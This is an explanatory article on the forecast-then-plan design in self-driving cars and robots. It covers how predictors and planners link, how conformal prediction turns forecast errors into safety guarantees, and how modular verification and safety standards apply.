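# Forecasting first and planning second in safety-critical autonomy: the case for separate modules and how they fail

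## What does it mean to forecast first and plan second?

A self-driving car or mobile robot has to move among people and vehicles whose next moves no sensor can measure. Many of these machines use a forecast-then-plan design, which splits the problem between two separate pieces of software. The predictor, usually a neural network, forecasts where nearby people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds. The planner takes that forecast as given and chooses a path that keeps some distance from the forecast positions. This design is a kind of modular pipeline, in which each module does one job and passes its result on. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) calls the modular pipeline the dominant paradigm of more than two decades of self-driving research.

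The car or robot whose motion the planner chooses is the ego vehicle. Any other moving road user or person near it is an agent. Suppose the ego vehicle is a car driving down a city street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the agent is a pedestrian standing at the kerb 30 metres ahead. At constant speed the car will pass in three seconds, with its centre 2 metres from the spot where the pedestrian now stands. The pedestrian may step out before then, or may not. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

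### One cycle, from sensor to brake

The pipeline begins when cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the street. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects and tracks each one. The list now includes a stationary pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Other software compares the sensor data with a stored map to locate the car.

The predictor receives this list, the recent motion of everything on it, and the map. It forecasts the pedestrian's position at each moment up to the horizon, the furthest future time the forecast covers. Horizons are short. In *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), for example, the predictors received one second of past motion and forecast the next six seconds in steps of a tenth of a second.

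The planner then produces a trajectory for the car, which is a path with a time attached to every point, and a control layer converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. By the time the brakes respond, the pedestrian may have moved, so the cycle starts again. The usual way to organise this repetition is model predictive control (MPC):

1. Measure where the ego vehicle and the agents are now.
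2. Forecast the agents' positions over the horizon.
3. Search for the sequence of steering and acceleration commands that best serves the goal, within the limits of the car's physics and a minimum distance from every forecast position.
4. Carry out the first command only, throw the rest away, and go back to step 1.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) tests this loop in a driving simulator, with a car crossing an intersection among four pedestrians. The planner looked five seconds ahead and replanned twice a second, so the car used the first of each plan's ten commands and discarded the rest. When the planner instead had to make a single plan for the whole 30-second run, the optimisation had no solution, because forecasts that far out are too uncertain to leave a safe path. In a simpler scene with three pedestrians,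 both methods worked, but the replanning robot took more direct routes. Its average penalty score, which is based on speed and so roughly reflects distance travelled, was 367, against 414 for the robot that committed to one plan at the start.

Replanning on a new forecast every half second corrects an old mistake only while the car still has room to act on the correction. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second should stop 5 metres short of a pedestrian at the kerb, which leaves it 25 metres. If the forecast immediately changes to predict that the pedestrian will step out, braking at 2 metres per second squared is enough, and passengers barely notice. If the change comes one second later, the car needs to brake at 3.3 metres per second squared. At one and a half seconds it needs 5, which is a hard stop, and at two seconds it needs 10, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver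 on a dry road.

### One path, several modes, or a region

The simplest forecast is a single path with no indication of uncertainty. A constant-velocity predictor, for example, assumes that everyone keeps moving at their current speed and in their current direction, so it predicts that the standing pedestrian will never move. The planner checks its trajectory against that path, finds that the 2 metres of clearance is enough, and holds its speed.

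A richer predictor outputs several modes, which are distinct possible futures, each with a weight. For the pedestrian these might be "waits" at 0.7 and "crosses" at 0.3. The learned predictors that Bouzidi and colleagues tested do this and also give a spread of possible positions around each mode. The standard benchmarks commonly allow six modes per agent. How useful the weights are depends on the planner that receives them. One of the two kinds of planner that Bouzidi and colleagues compared plans against the most probable mode and discards the others, relying on frequent replanning to catch mistakes. In the pedestrian example, it plans as if the pedestrian will wait until "crosses" becomes the more probable mode.

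The other is a contingency planner. It keeps separate plans for different modes but starts them all with the same commands, so the car can delay the choice until the pedestrian's intention is clearer. For a pedestrian at the kerb, it might keep two plans, "continue" and "stop", that both begin by slowing at 1 metre per second squared for one second. If the pedestrian then steps out, the car must brake at 2.6 metres per second squared to stop in time, compared with 3.3 if it had held its speed. If the pedestrian stays put, the car has lost 1 metre per second of speed.

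The third form is a prediction region: an area around a forecast position that should contain the agent's true position with a stated probability. The share of cases in which it really does is the region's coverage. Lindemann and colleagues draw a circle around each forecast position and size it by conformal prediction, a method that works from the predictor's past errors. Their planner adds the circle's radius to the safety distance. If *p* is the car's planned position at some future moment, *ŷ* the pedestrian's forecast position at that moment, *ε* the safety distance and *C* the radius, the plan must satisfy

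‖p − ŷ‖ ≥ ε + C.

This follows from the triangle inequality. If the pedestrian's true position lies inside the circle, it is at most *C* from the forecast, so the car is still at least *ε* from the pedestrian. The planner does not have to predict which way the pedestrian will go.

The circles grow as the forecast looks further ahead. With a safety distance of 1.5 metres and a radius of 1.8 metres at three seconds, the car would have to pass 3.3 metres from the forecast position. Its lane allows only 2, so it must slow down or move 1.3 metres towards the centre line, even if the pedestrian stands still. Forecasting a region makes the planner's caution explicit, but the planner then has to allow for every direction the pedestrian could have gone.

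### Scoring a forecast, and scoring a drive

One of the two ways engineers test these systems is the open-loop test. They show the predictor the first part of a recorded traffic scene and compare its forecast with what happened next. No vehicle acts on the forecast. One common score is the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted path, so a predictor gets a perfect score if one of its paths matches the pedestrian's crossing, even if it gave that path a probability of 0.01.

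In a closed-loop test, the planner receives the forecast, the ego vehicle moves, and the scene advances. The score measures collisions, progress and comfort. Bouzidi and colleagues used a simulator called nuPlan, which starts each scene from a real driving log and sets the score to zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision. They also ran an oracle predictor, which gives the planner the agents' true future motion from the log. If the car drives badly even with these perfect forecasts, the predictor is not the cause.

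In a closed-loop test, the planner's decisions move the ego vehicle, but the other agents may still be recordings. nuPlan can move them with a simple driver model that responds to the car. Bouzidi and colleagues replayed the logs instead, so that every predictor faced identical traffic. A replayed pedestrian steps off the kerb at the same instant whether the car is braking or speeding up.

### Who responds to whom

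Pedestrians watch the car, and a person at the kerb who sees it slow down is more likely to cross. The forecast-then-plan design differs from its rivals in how it handles this reaction.

Lindemann and colleagues call a design non-interactive if it forecasts the agents first and then feeds the forecast into planning, and interactive if it works out forecast and plan together to capture the effect of one on the other. Forecast-then-plan is the non-interactive kind; joint planning covers the interactive designs. The difference fits into one line of notation. Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning-Based Automated Driving*, define prediction as estimating

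P(Y | X, I),

the probability of future motions *Y* given everyone's past motion *X* and the surroundings *I*, such as the map and the traffic lights. The ego vehicle's own past usually belongs to *X*, so a predictor can take into account that the car has already begun to brake. The ego vehicle's future does not appear. One type of joint planning puts it in, and estimates P(Y | X, I, candidate plan) afresh for each plan under consideration. "Waits" might then have a weight of 0.95 if the car holds its speed and 0.2 if it brakes, where the non-interactive predictor has a single 0.7 for both.

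Lindemann and colleagues state that the single number depends on the assumption that the car's motion does not change the distribution of the pedestrians' motion. They consider this approximately true for a car that drives conservatively, but note that it can fail when a robot comes too close to someone.

Hagedorn and colleagues show the consequence with a lane change. The ego vehicle is trying to merge into a lane where another car is driving, and the predictor outputs three modes for that car. Each merging plan collides with one of them, so the ego vehicle picks the conservative plan and never reaches the lane. A planner whose forecasts depended on its own plan could predict that the other driver would probably brake to let it in. That prediction could be wrong, and Hagedorn and colleagues warn of overconfident driving in such systems. Another type of joint planning computes motions for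 everybody at once and picks the best combined scenario, such as "car yields, pedestrian crosses", but the pedestrian may not act as the scenario assumes.

A single network that maps sensor data to motion may contain no separate forecast at all. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced everything between camera and controls, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules, with one neural network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi alongside Tesla as companies pursuing this approach. Some anticipation probably remains in such a network. Hagedorn and colleagues reason that human drivers brake because of what they expect to happen, so a network that learns to copy their braking may also learn to anticipate. It might slow down near a person leaning forward at the kerb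 without producing a forecast that an engineer could read.

"End-to-end", the common name for this approach, is confusing because a system can be trained as a whole and still forecast before it plans. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term overloaded, because many systems that carry it still have internal structure. The driving system UniAD, for example, consists entirely of learned modules, but its planning module uses the output of earlier ones, and Hagedorn and colleagues class it with the designs in which the plan follows the forecast.

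It is hard to tell whether Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, forecasts first and plans second. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component, the World Decoder, both predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectories, and a separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories. Waymo does not say there whether its forecasts change with the candidate trajectory.

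### Where the design came from

Control engineers were splitting uncertain problems in two long before anyone built a pedestrian predictor. Lindquist (1968), in *On Optimal Stochastic Control with Smoothed Information*, gives an early statement of the Separation Theorem. To steer a system that noisy instruments observe only in part, solve one control problem as if there were no noise and the system's state were known exactly. Separately, solve one filtering problem, which yields the best estimate of the state from the measurements so far. The optimal command is then

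u(t) = K(t) x̂(t),

where the gain *K* comes from the control problem and the estimate *x̂* from the filter. Neither calculation needs the other's result.

Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, write that estimation and control can be solved separately "in certain cases", the basic one being a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. They add that early papers often made the mistake of assuming, without proof, that the size of the estimation error does not depend on the control. Lindquist's 1968 example is an aircraft that uses radar to follow undulating ground. The ground does not react to the aircraft, but a pedestrian may react to a car, and a hard rule against collisions is not a quadratic cost. The separation theorem is therefore a precedent for forecasting first and planning second, but it does not prove that the two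 can be separated in driving.

Robotics adopted the habit of forecasting first and planning second mostly because it was convenient. Du Toit (2010), in *Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, and Uncertain Environments*, considers a service robot carrying food through a crowded cafeteria and says that most earlier work had separated estimation, prediction and planning "for simplicity". He thought this was a mistake for such a robot, since its path affects how well it can see the people around it. He also objected that planners ignored future measurements. When a car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb, such a planner treats the pedestrian's position three seconds from now as if the car would make no further observations, although it will make many in that time.

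Du Toit's remedy was to assume that the most probable measurement arrives at each future step. This leaves the centre of the forecast where it was and shrinks the uncertainty around it. In one of his simulations, his planner steers the robot between two approaching agents, while an ordinary MPC planner goes around them. Du Toit and Burdick (2011) published the method in a journal article, *Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, and wrote that it "integrates prediction, estimation, and planning".

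Lindemann and colleagues nevertheless cite that paper as an example of non-interactive planning, and both descriptions are fair. Du Toit and Burdick integrated mainly the robot's own future knowledge. In most of the thesis simulations, the agents ignore the robot. Only the last set includes agents that respond to it, some friendly and some adversarial.

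## Why should separate modules be easier to verify?

Early robot builders separated forecasting from planning mostly for convenience. Engineers who defend the separation today usually have a stronger reason. They expect two modules with a simple link between them to be easier to verify than one system in which every part affects every other. Verifying a system means providing evidence, by proof or testing, that it meets a stated requirement. For the car approaching the pedestrian at the kerb, the requirement might be that it stays at least 1.5 metres from everyone in at least 95 drives out of 100.

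The argument has three premises:

1. The planner is safe on one condition. If every agent stays inside its prediction region, the car keeps its safety distance. Engineers can prove this without knowing anything about how pedestrians behave.
2. Engineers can measure how often agents do stay inside their regions. They run the predictor on recorded traffic and count. Because the forecast ignores the ego vehicle's plan, they need no "what if" data, meaning data on what people would have done had the car driven differently.
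3. The two results combine into a bound on the whole system. If someone leaves their region in at most 5% of drives, the car breaks its safety distance in at most 5% of drives.

Lindemann and colleagues give each premise a mathematical form. The planner's proof uses the safety distance widened by the region's radius, and it needs the optimisation to find a plan that keeps this distance at every step. For the measurement, they run the predictor on calibration data, which are recorded trajectories that they kept out of its training. Their driving test used 1,500 of them. The combination then takes one line:

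P(too close) ≤ P(too close and everyone inside) + P(someone outside) ≤ 0 + 0.05.

The zero comes from the planner's proof, and the 0.05 comes from the measurement. At the simulated intersection, the car violated its safety distance in 1 of 100 test runs, fewer than the roughly 5 the bound allows.

Separate modules are appealing largely because a recording shows only one course of events and contains no "what if" data. If the recorded car braked and the pedestrian crossed, nobody can tell from the recording whether she would have crossed in front of a car that held its speed. A joint planner that gives "she waits" a weight of 0.95 under one plan and 0.2 under another makes two forecasts, and engineers can check only one of them against the recording. A predictor that ignores the plan makes a single forecast, which they can check. Lindemann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing interactive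 designs offered no quantifiable safety guarantees. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a similar gap for end-to-end systems in 2026, where most public papers report better benchmark scores and formal verification is much less developed.

### A contract between modules

Computer scientists would call the arrangement between predictor and planner a contract. A contract has an assumption and a guarantee, and a module satisfies it if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. For the whole pipeline, the contracts might look like this:

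| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The weather is within the sensors' limits | Every agent is on the object list, near its true position |
| Predictor | The object list is right, and people behave as they did in the recordings | Everyone stays inside their region in 95% of drives |
| Planner | Everyone stays inside their region | The trajectory is drivable and keeps 1.5 metres from everyone |
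| Control | The trajectory is drivable | The car follows the trajectory |

Engineers can check the rows one at a time and chain the results. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly argues that, for software services in general, fixed interfaces let engineers assure each service independently, provided that each meets its specification.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) is an early statement of the idea for systems that contain neural networks. To prove a property P of the whole system, engineers find an assumption A, then show that the conventional software satisfies "if A, then P" and that the neural network satisfies A. The hard part, according to the paper, is finding an A for which both can be shown. The boundary between forecasting and planning suits this method because a forecast such as "the pedestrian will be inside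 this circle in three seconds" describes physical positions and can be checked against the log three seconds later. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the system earlier, between the vision software and the controller. Established methods can analyse the controller, but the behaviour of a network that reads camera images is hard to describe precisely.

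In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) work through a complete example, an emergency-braking system that must keep its distance from the car in front. The perception module takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. If the result is below a danger threshold, the control module commands full braking, and the brakes must then slow the car by a given amount. Vin and colleagues prove the control contract in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, because the contract does not depend on traffic or weather. For the brakes, they assume a 99% success rate, which separate tests could supply.

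In one perception example, the radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median of the radar, laser and camera readings is accurate even if the camera is wrong, because the other two are accurate. Only cases where one or both conditions fail need testing.

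Suppose, for illustration, that the manufacturers' guarantees cover 70% of driving conditions and that engineers run 1,000 simulations without a failure. If they spread the runs over all conditions, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about 0.3% of the time. If they run all 1,000 in the uncovered 30%, the 0.3% bound applies only to those conditions, and the overall bound drops to about 0.09%. Vin and colleagues report that their method gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing.

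Splitting a system can also weaken the guarantee for the whole. If two modules meet their contracts with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*, and we don't know how often their failures coincide, we can conclude only that both meet their contracts with probability at least *p₁* + *p₂* − 1. Ten modules at 99.9% each give a bound of only 99%.

The proofs may be getting faster to write. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time. For a drone example of similar complexity, they used the AI coding tool Claude Code, which took a few minutes, and Lean checked the result.

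### Tracing faults and replacing parts

The interface also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. Suppose the car passes 1 metre from the pedestrian. Engineers can use the log to check each module in turn. If she is missing from the object list, perception failed. If she was on the list but walked out of her predicted region, they look at the predictor. If she stayed inside the region and the planned trajectory still came too close, the planner has a bug, because its proof rules this out. If the planned trajectory was safe but the car strayed from it, they look at the control layer. A single network that maps camera images to steering commands doesn't produce these intermediate outputs, so engineers can't trace the failure this way.

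Tracing a failure to one module is harder in practice. A predictor with 95% coverage may be wrong in 5% of drives, so engineers have to count misses over many drives to tell whether it is defective. The car can also drive badly when every module meets its contract, for example when the predicted regions are accurate but so large that they leave the car no path.

Replacing a predictor is straightforward in principle. Lindemann and colleagues' proof depends on the predictor only through the radius of its regions, so a team with a better predictor can run the calibration data through it and compute new radii without changing the planner's proof. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) claims more generally that engineers can reuse much of a component-level safety analysis when one component changes. Vin and colleagues point out that if engineers have tested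 a system only as a whole, any change invalidates the earlier tests, and that developers may retrain machine-learning components often.

*Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) describes the design philosophy of Five AI, a British company that ran trials in London. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues prefer to build safety rules into the planner as hard constraints instead of checking a finished planner afterwards, and they want prediction that is "interpretable as well as verifiable". One of their predictors, GRIT, uses decision trees to infer where another driver is heading. The trees translate into logical formulas, so a solver can check whether they have a required property. GRIT was about as accurate as deep-learning methods. With another predictor, Flash, they could isolate one component's effect on the forecast error.

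However, Five AI's system IGP2 combines forecasting and planning. It infers other drivers' goals and then searches for a plan by simulating everyone's future manoeuvres together. The company's work therefore supports readable, checkable modules more than it supports forecasting first and planning second. Hawasly and colleagues also write that interpretability is necessary for safe prediction but not sufficient.

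The other statements from industry are brief. Bouzidi and colleagues, several of them at the car-parts supplier Continental, write in their introduction that modular systems remain popular because of "interpretability, safety validation, and developmental tractability", but their experiments do not test this. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals*, a paper from the supplier Bosch and two universities, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) agree that separation simplifies design and the evaluation of modules. They add that it limits the planner's ability to react to other road users and influence them, especially in dense traffic.

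### What the safety standards require

Safety standards for vehicles leave plenty of room for modular evidence, but their published scopes contain no requirement to separate forecasting from planning.

ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions. According to ISO's summary, its software part has separate requirements for designing the architecture, verifying each software unit, integrating the units and testing the result. A guideline from the German industry association ZVEI explains the related idea of "freedom from interference", which requires engineers either to prevent one piece of software from disturbing another or to detect the disturbance and limit its effects. Freedom from interference does not protect the planner from a wrong forecast that arrives through the proper channel in the correct format. BSI, the British standards body, notes in its summary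 that ISO 26262 does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems. A predictor that runs without a bug on healthy hardware but wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait has not malfunctioned in the standard's sense.

ISO (2022) covers that case in a companion standard, ISO 21448, on "the safety of the intended functionality". It applies to hazards that arise because a function is not good enough, including functions that use machine learning. The standard has separate clauses for verifying sensing, planning algorithms and actuation, but prediction has no heading of its own. Later clauses cover verifying the integrated system and scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, so checking the modules is only part of verification.

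UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument covers the whole "item", which can include infrastructure and services outside the vehicle (UL, 2023, third edition). According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), acceptability under the standard depends on the item's overall risk, and whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means. UL Standards & Engagement, the publisher, gives the example of asking what happens if a pedestrian enters the roadway unexpectedly. The answer should cover how prediction, braking and other functions respond, what timing they assume and what evidence supports this.

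The forecast-then-plan argument fits this format well. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) offers a safety-case template in which every step is a deduction except at the bottom level, where claims rest directly on evidence such as test results. The planner's proof would be a deduction, and the coverage figure would be at the bottom level. The format does not make that figure more reliable, and UL describes its own requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

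### Where the weight rests

The proof about the planner is geometry, and combining it with the coverage measurement is arithmetic, so nearly all the doubt is about the measurement itself. Modules guarantee all but two of the assumptions in the table of contracts: that the weather is within the sensors' limits, and that people behave as they did in the recordings.

A company can choose not to drive its cars in snow. Under UL 4600, its safety case must still deal with snow that the forecast missed, for example by arguing that a car can stop in its lane and will rarely need to. The company cannot exclude people's reactions to its own cars in the same way.

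Lindemann and colleagues' assumption that the car does not affect how people move is a claim about people, not about the software. The predictor ignores the ego vehicle's plan because engineers built it that way, but pedestrians may still react to the car. If they do, the measured coverage applies to drives in which someone else was driving. Engineers still lack data on how people would respond to different plans, and the design relies on the assumption instead.

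Replacing the planner is harder than replacing the predictor. The planner's proof holds for every possible drive, so a new predictor cannot invalidate it. The predictor's coverage figure is an average over particular drives, and a new planner may lead to different drives. Strictly, the old figure carries over only if people behave the same way around both planners.

The interface loses information too. Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues note in *PARA-Drive* that modules apply thresholds and filters before passing on their results. Suppose the perception software lists an object only if its confidence is at least 50%, and a child half-hidden behind a parked van scores 40%. The software leaves the child off the list, the predictor draws no region, and the car passes at full speed even though the planner has satisfied its contract. A human driver who was equally unsure would probably have slowed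 down.

Prediction regions discard even more information. In Lindemann and colleagues' experiments, the radius comes from the largest forecasting error among all the pedestrians in a scene, so a person standing still gets the same circle as a person running. A narrow interface makes the proof easy partly because it leaves out such details. Engineers could pass more information, such as where each person is looking, but they would then have to write and verify a more detailed contract on both sides of the interface. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) already lists developing and maintaining the connections between modules as a significant drawback of modular systems.

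These problems explain why module tests do not add up to a system test. Each module test shows only that the module works if its assumption holds. In Vin and colleagues' definition, a run in which the assumption is false satisfies the contract automatically, so if the pedestrian leaves her predicted region and the car hits her, the planner still passes. Hawasly and colleagues observe that prediction and planning software is normally designed as if its input were correct, which no real perception system can ensure. In one of their simulations, a lidar detector misses a vehicle and the car collides with it. They follow the safety researcher Nancy Leveson in holding that reliability is not sufficient for safety, and they test the assembled system in large-scale simulation. To make this practical, they replace the detector with a statistical model that makes similar mistakes and needs less computation.

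Simulation only partly tests the crucial assumption. Vin and colleagues state that their test results hold for the simulated system, and simulated pedestrians react to a car only in the ways that a programmer or a dataset has supplied. On real roads, however, the contract gives engineers something definite to count. If it specifies 95% coverage per drive, someone should leave their predicted region in no more than about 50 of 1,000 drives. If this happens in 120, the assumption has failed, and engineers can find this out without waiting for a crash.

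## How does a forecast's uncertainty become a safety guarantee?

The predictor's own probabilities are a poor basis for the 95% in its contract. A neural network may assign a probability to each of its modes, but pedestrians won't necessarily cross in 30% of the cases where it gave crossing a 30% probability. Conformal prediction instead bases the figure on the predictor's past errors.

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the method in a 2005 book. Lindemann and colleagues used it to build a planner. To their knowledge, theirs was the first safety guarantee for planning among moving agents that assumes nothing about the predictor or the form of the agents' distribution.

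### The radius of one circle

Take one pedestrian and one moment, three seconds from now. The engineers have *K* calibration trajectories, each a recording of someone walking. They run the predictor on the first part of each recording and measure the distance between the forecast position *ŷ* and the position *y* that the person had really reached three seconds later:

e = ‖y − ŷ‖.

Statisticians call this error a nonconformity score. The *K* recordings give *K* errors, which the engineers sort from smallest to largest.

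Suppose there are 19 recorded forecast errors, and the pedestrian now at the kerb will produce a twentieth. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the errors are ranked by size. It is the largest with probability 1/20. Otherwise it is no larger than the largest recorded error, so a circle of that radius around the forecast position contains the pedestrian with probability 95%.

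The general rule for a failure rate *d* is to take the *r*-th smallest recorded error as the radius *C*, where

r = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − d)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. It works for the same reason as the small example:

1. The new error is at most the *r*-th smallest recorded error exactly when it is among the *r* smallest of all *K* + 1 errors. If it is among them, at most *r* − 1 recorded errors lie below it, so the *r*-th smallest cannot. If it is not, at least *r* recorded errors lie below it.
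2. Every place in the order is equally likely, so the new error is among the *r* smallest with probability *r*/(*K* + 1). (Ties between errors can only raise this.)
3. Because of the rounding up, *r* is at least (*K* + 1)(1 − *d*), so the probability is at least 1 − *d*.

The proof assumes nothing about how people walk or how good the predictor is. A bad predictor makes large errors, so its circles are large, but they still contain people at the promised rate. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which plans paths for a robot that balances on a ball, uses the same radius and notes that the proof requires only that the rank be uniform.

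For a single step, the circles are also hardly larger than they need to be. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, that the coverage is at most 1 − *d* + 1/(*K* + 1) when ties are impossible. With 2,000 recordings, the coverage exceeds 1 − *d* by at most 0.05 percentage points.

With too few recordings, the method can't produce a usable circle. For example, with 18 recordings and a failure rate of 5%, the formula gives *r* = 19, but there are only 18 errors. By convention, engineers add an infinite error to the end of the list, so the radius becomes infinite. They then have to collect more recordings or accept a higher failure rate.

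The calibration trajectories are not used for training because a network usually makes smaller errors on its training data, so calibrating on that data would produce circles that are too small. The original form of conformal prediction avoided this problem by training a new predictor for every calibration point, which is far too slow for neural networks, as Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*. The variant that Lindemann and colleagues use splits the data once and trains once.

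### Twenty circles at once

A car needs a circle for every future step, and the errors at successive steps are not exchangeable. Someone who is already a metre from her forecast position after two seconds will probably be further off after three. Engineers therefore treat each recording as one unit, which contributes one error to a separate list for each future step. Each list gives the radius for that step.

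To combine the steps, Lindemann and colleagues use Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It holds whether or not the events are independent. If the drive has *T* steps and the engineers allow a total failure rate *δ*, they give each step a rate of *d* = *δ*/*T*. Then

P(outside the circle at some step) ≤ T × d = δ.

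In their first simulation, *K* was 2,000, *T* was 20 and the total failure rate was 0.05. The rate for each step is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the rank is 2,001 × 0.9975 = 1,995.9975, which rounds up to 1,996. The radius at each step is therefore the fifth-largest of the 2,000 errors. A single step at a failure rate of 5% would use the hundredth-largest.

| Recordings | Steps | Failure rate per step | Rank | Radius |
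|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 5% | 1,901 | 100th-largest error |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.25% | 1,996 | 5th-largest error |
| 399 | 20 | 0.25% | 399 | Largest error |
| 398 | 20 | 0.25% | 399 | Infinite |

At this failure rate, 20 steps require at least 399 recordings, and with only 399, the single most extreme recording determines the size of the circle.

A small calibration set also makes the true failure rate less predictable. The 0.25% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, and the true rate for the one they have can be higher or lower. Cleaveland and colleagues note that the coverage from one set follows a beta distribution, which narrows as the set grows. With 399 recordings, there is roughly a 14% chance that the true failure rate at a given step is more than twice the target. With 2,000, the chance is about 3%.

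### From circles to a safe plan

The planner now adds each radius to the safety distance. By the triangle inequality, the car then keeps at least the safety distance from anyone who is inside their circle. The same argument covers other requirements, such as one robot staying close to another that it is following. Lindemann and colleagues write the requirement as *c*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0, where *x* is the state of the car and *y* the position of the agents, and assume that *c* changes by at most *L* for every metre that *y* moves. The planner then enforces *c*(*x*, *ŷ*) ≥ *L* × *C*, where *ŷ* is the forecast position and *C* the radius. For keeping a distance, *L* is 1.

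The simplest planner makes one plan at the start and sticks to it. It needs the 20 circles drawn at time zero. If the optimisation has a solution, the car keeps its distance throughout with probability at least 95%.

A planner that replans at every step uses many more circles, because the forecast for step 15 made at step 10 differs from the one made at step 2. With 20 steps, there are 210 pairs of forecast step and target step. The engineers compute all the radii before the drive, so the car only has to look them up. The safety proof, however, uses just 20 of them. The car carries out one command and then replans, so safety depends on whether the pedestrian is inside the circle for the next step. Each of those 20 one-step circles fails at a rate of 0.25%, and the sum is again 5%. The circles for later steps aren't used in the proof, but they steer the car away from places where it would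 later have no safe move.

The theorem for the replanning car has three conditions:

1. The car's motion does not change the distribution of the agents' trajectories.
2. The calibration trajectories are independent draws from the same distribution as the trajectories that the car will meet.
3. The optimisation has a solution at every step.

The first two conditions make the new trajectory exchangeable with the recordings. If either fails, the 95% guarantee no longer follows, although for small departures from the second condition Lindemann and colleagues suggest a "robust" variant that enlarges the circles to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the original. Unlike with the first two, the car can detect a failure of the third condition immediately, because the solver returns no plan. They assume that the third condition holds, which they consider reasonable if the agents'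 positions at the far end of the horizon do not change much from one step to the next.

### Two simulations

In the first simulation, three pedestrians walked around a robot for two and a half seconds, in steps of an eighth of a second. Lindemann and colleagues checked the 20 circles drawn at time zero on 500 new trajectories. Everyone stayed inside every circle in 498 of them, or 99.6%, compared with the guaranteed 95%. The circles for distant steps shrink as those steps come closer, so the robot that replanned could take more direct routes than the one that kept its first plan.

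The second was the intersection with four pedestrians, where 1 of 100 runs broke the safety distance. The guarantee does not strictly apply to this simulation, because the planner departed from the theorem in three ways. First, the run lasted 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues computed the radii as if it lasted 30, since they had only 1,500 calibration trajectories. Adding up the allowed failure rate per step over all 60 steps gives a bound of 10 failures in 100 runs, not the 5 they compare their result with. Second, the radius for a given number of steps ahead was similar throughout the drive, and they used its smallest value everywhere. Third, the car in the simulator moved slightly differently from the planner's model, so they let the planner break the distance rule a little when it would otherwise have found no plan.

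The car still did better than either bound. The one-step circles contained the pedestrians 99.985% of the time, more than the 99.83% the calculation required. This suggests that the circles are larger than necessary, at least in a simulator where the first two conditions hold by construction. They hold because the test trajectories came from the same source as the calibration data and the experimenters had collected them beforehand.

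The room to spare comes mostly from Boole's inequality, which sums the risk over the time steps. Suppose the predictor expects a pedestrian to wait, but she steps out after one second. She may then be outside her circle at every step from the eighth to the twentieth, and the sum counts this one mistake 13 times. The overcounting leads to larger circles, so the car has to slow down or swerve for people who are not in its way.

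### One score for the whole trajectory

Cleaveland and colleagues avoid the sum by giving each recording one error for the whole trajectory. They multiply the error at each step by a weight and take the largest result:

R = max(α₁e₁, α₂e₂, …, α_T e_T).

Conformal prediction then runs once on these scores, at the full failure rate of 5%, and gives one number *C*. The circle at step *t* has radius *C*/*α_t*. If the new score is at most *C*, the pedestrian is inside every circle. A trajectory in which the pedestrian is outside the circle at 13 steps now counts as one failure. The minimum number of recordings falls from 399 to 19 and no longer depends on the number of steps.

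The weights are necessary because errors grow with time. If a typical error is 0.2 metres after one second and 1 metre after three, the unweighted maximum is nearly always the later error, and the early circle becomes as large as the late one. Weighting the early error five times as heavily puts both on the same scale, so if the circle at three seconds has a radius of 1.8 metres, the one at one second has a radius of 0.36 metres. Cleaveland and colleagues optimise the weights to make *C* as small as possible, using recordings set aside for this purpose. If they also used those recordings for calibration, the weights would fit the calibration trajectories better than a new one, and the new trajectory would no longer be exchangeable with them.

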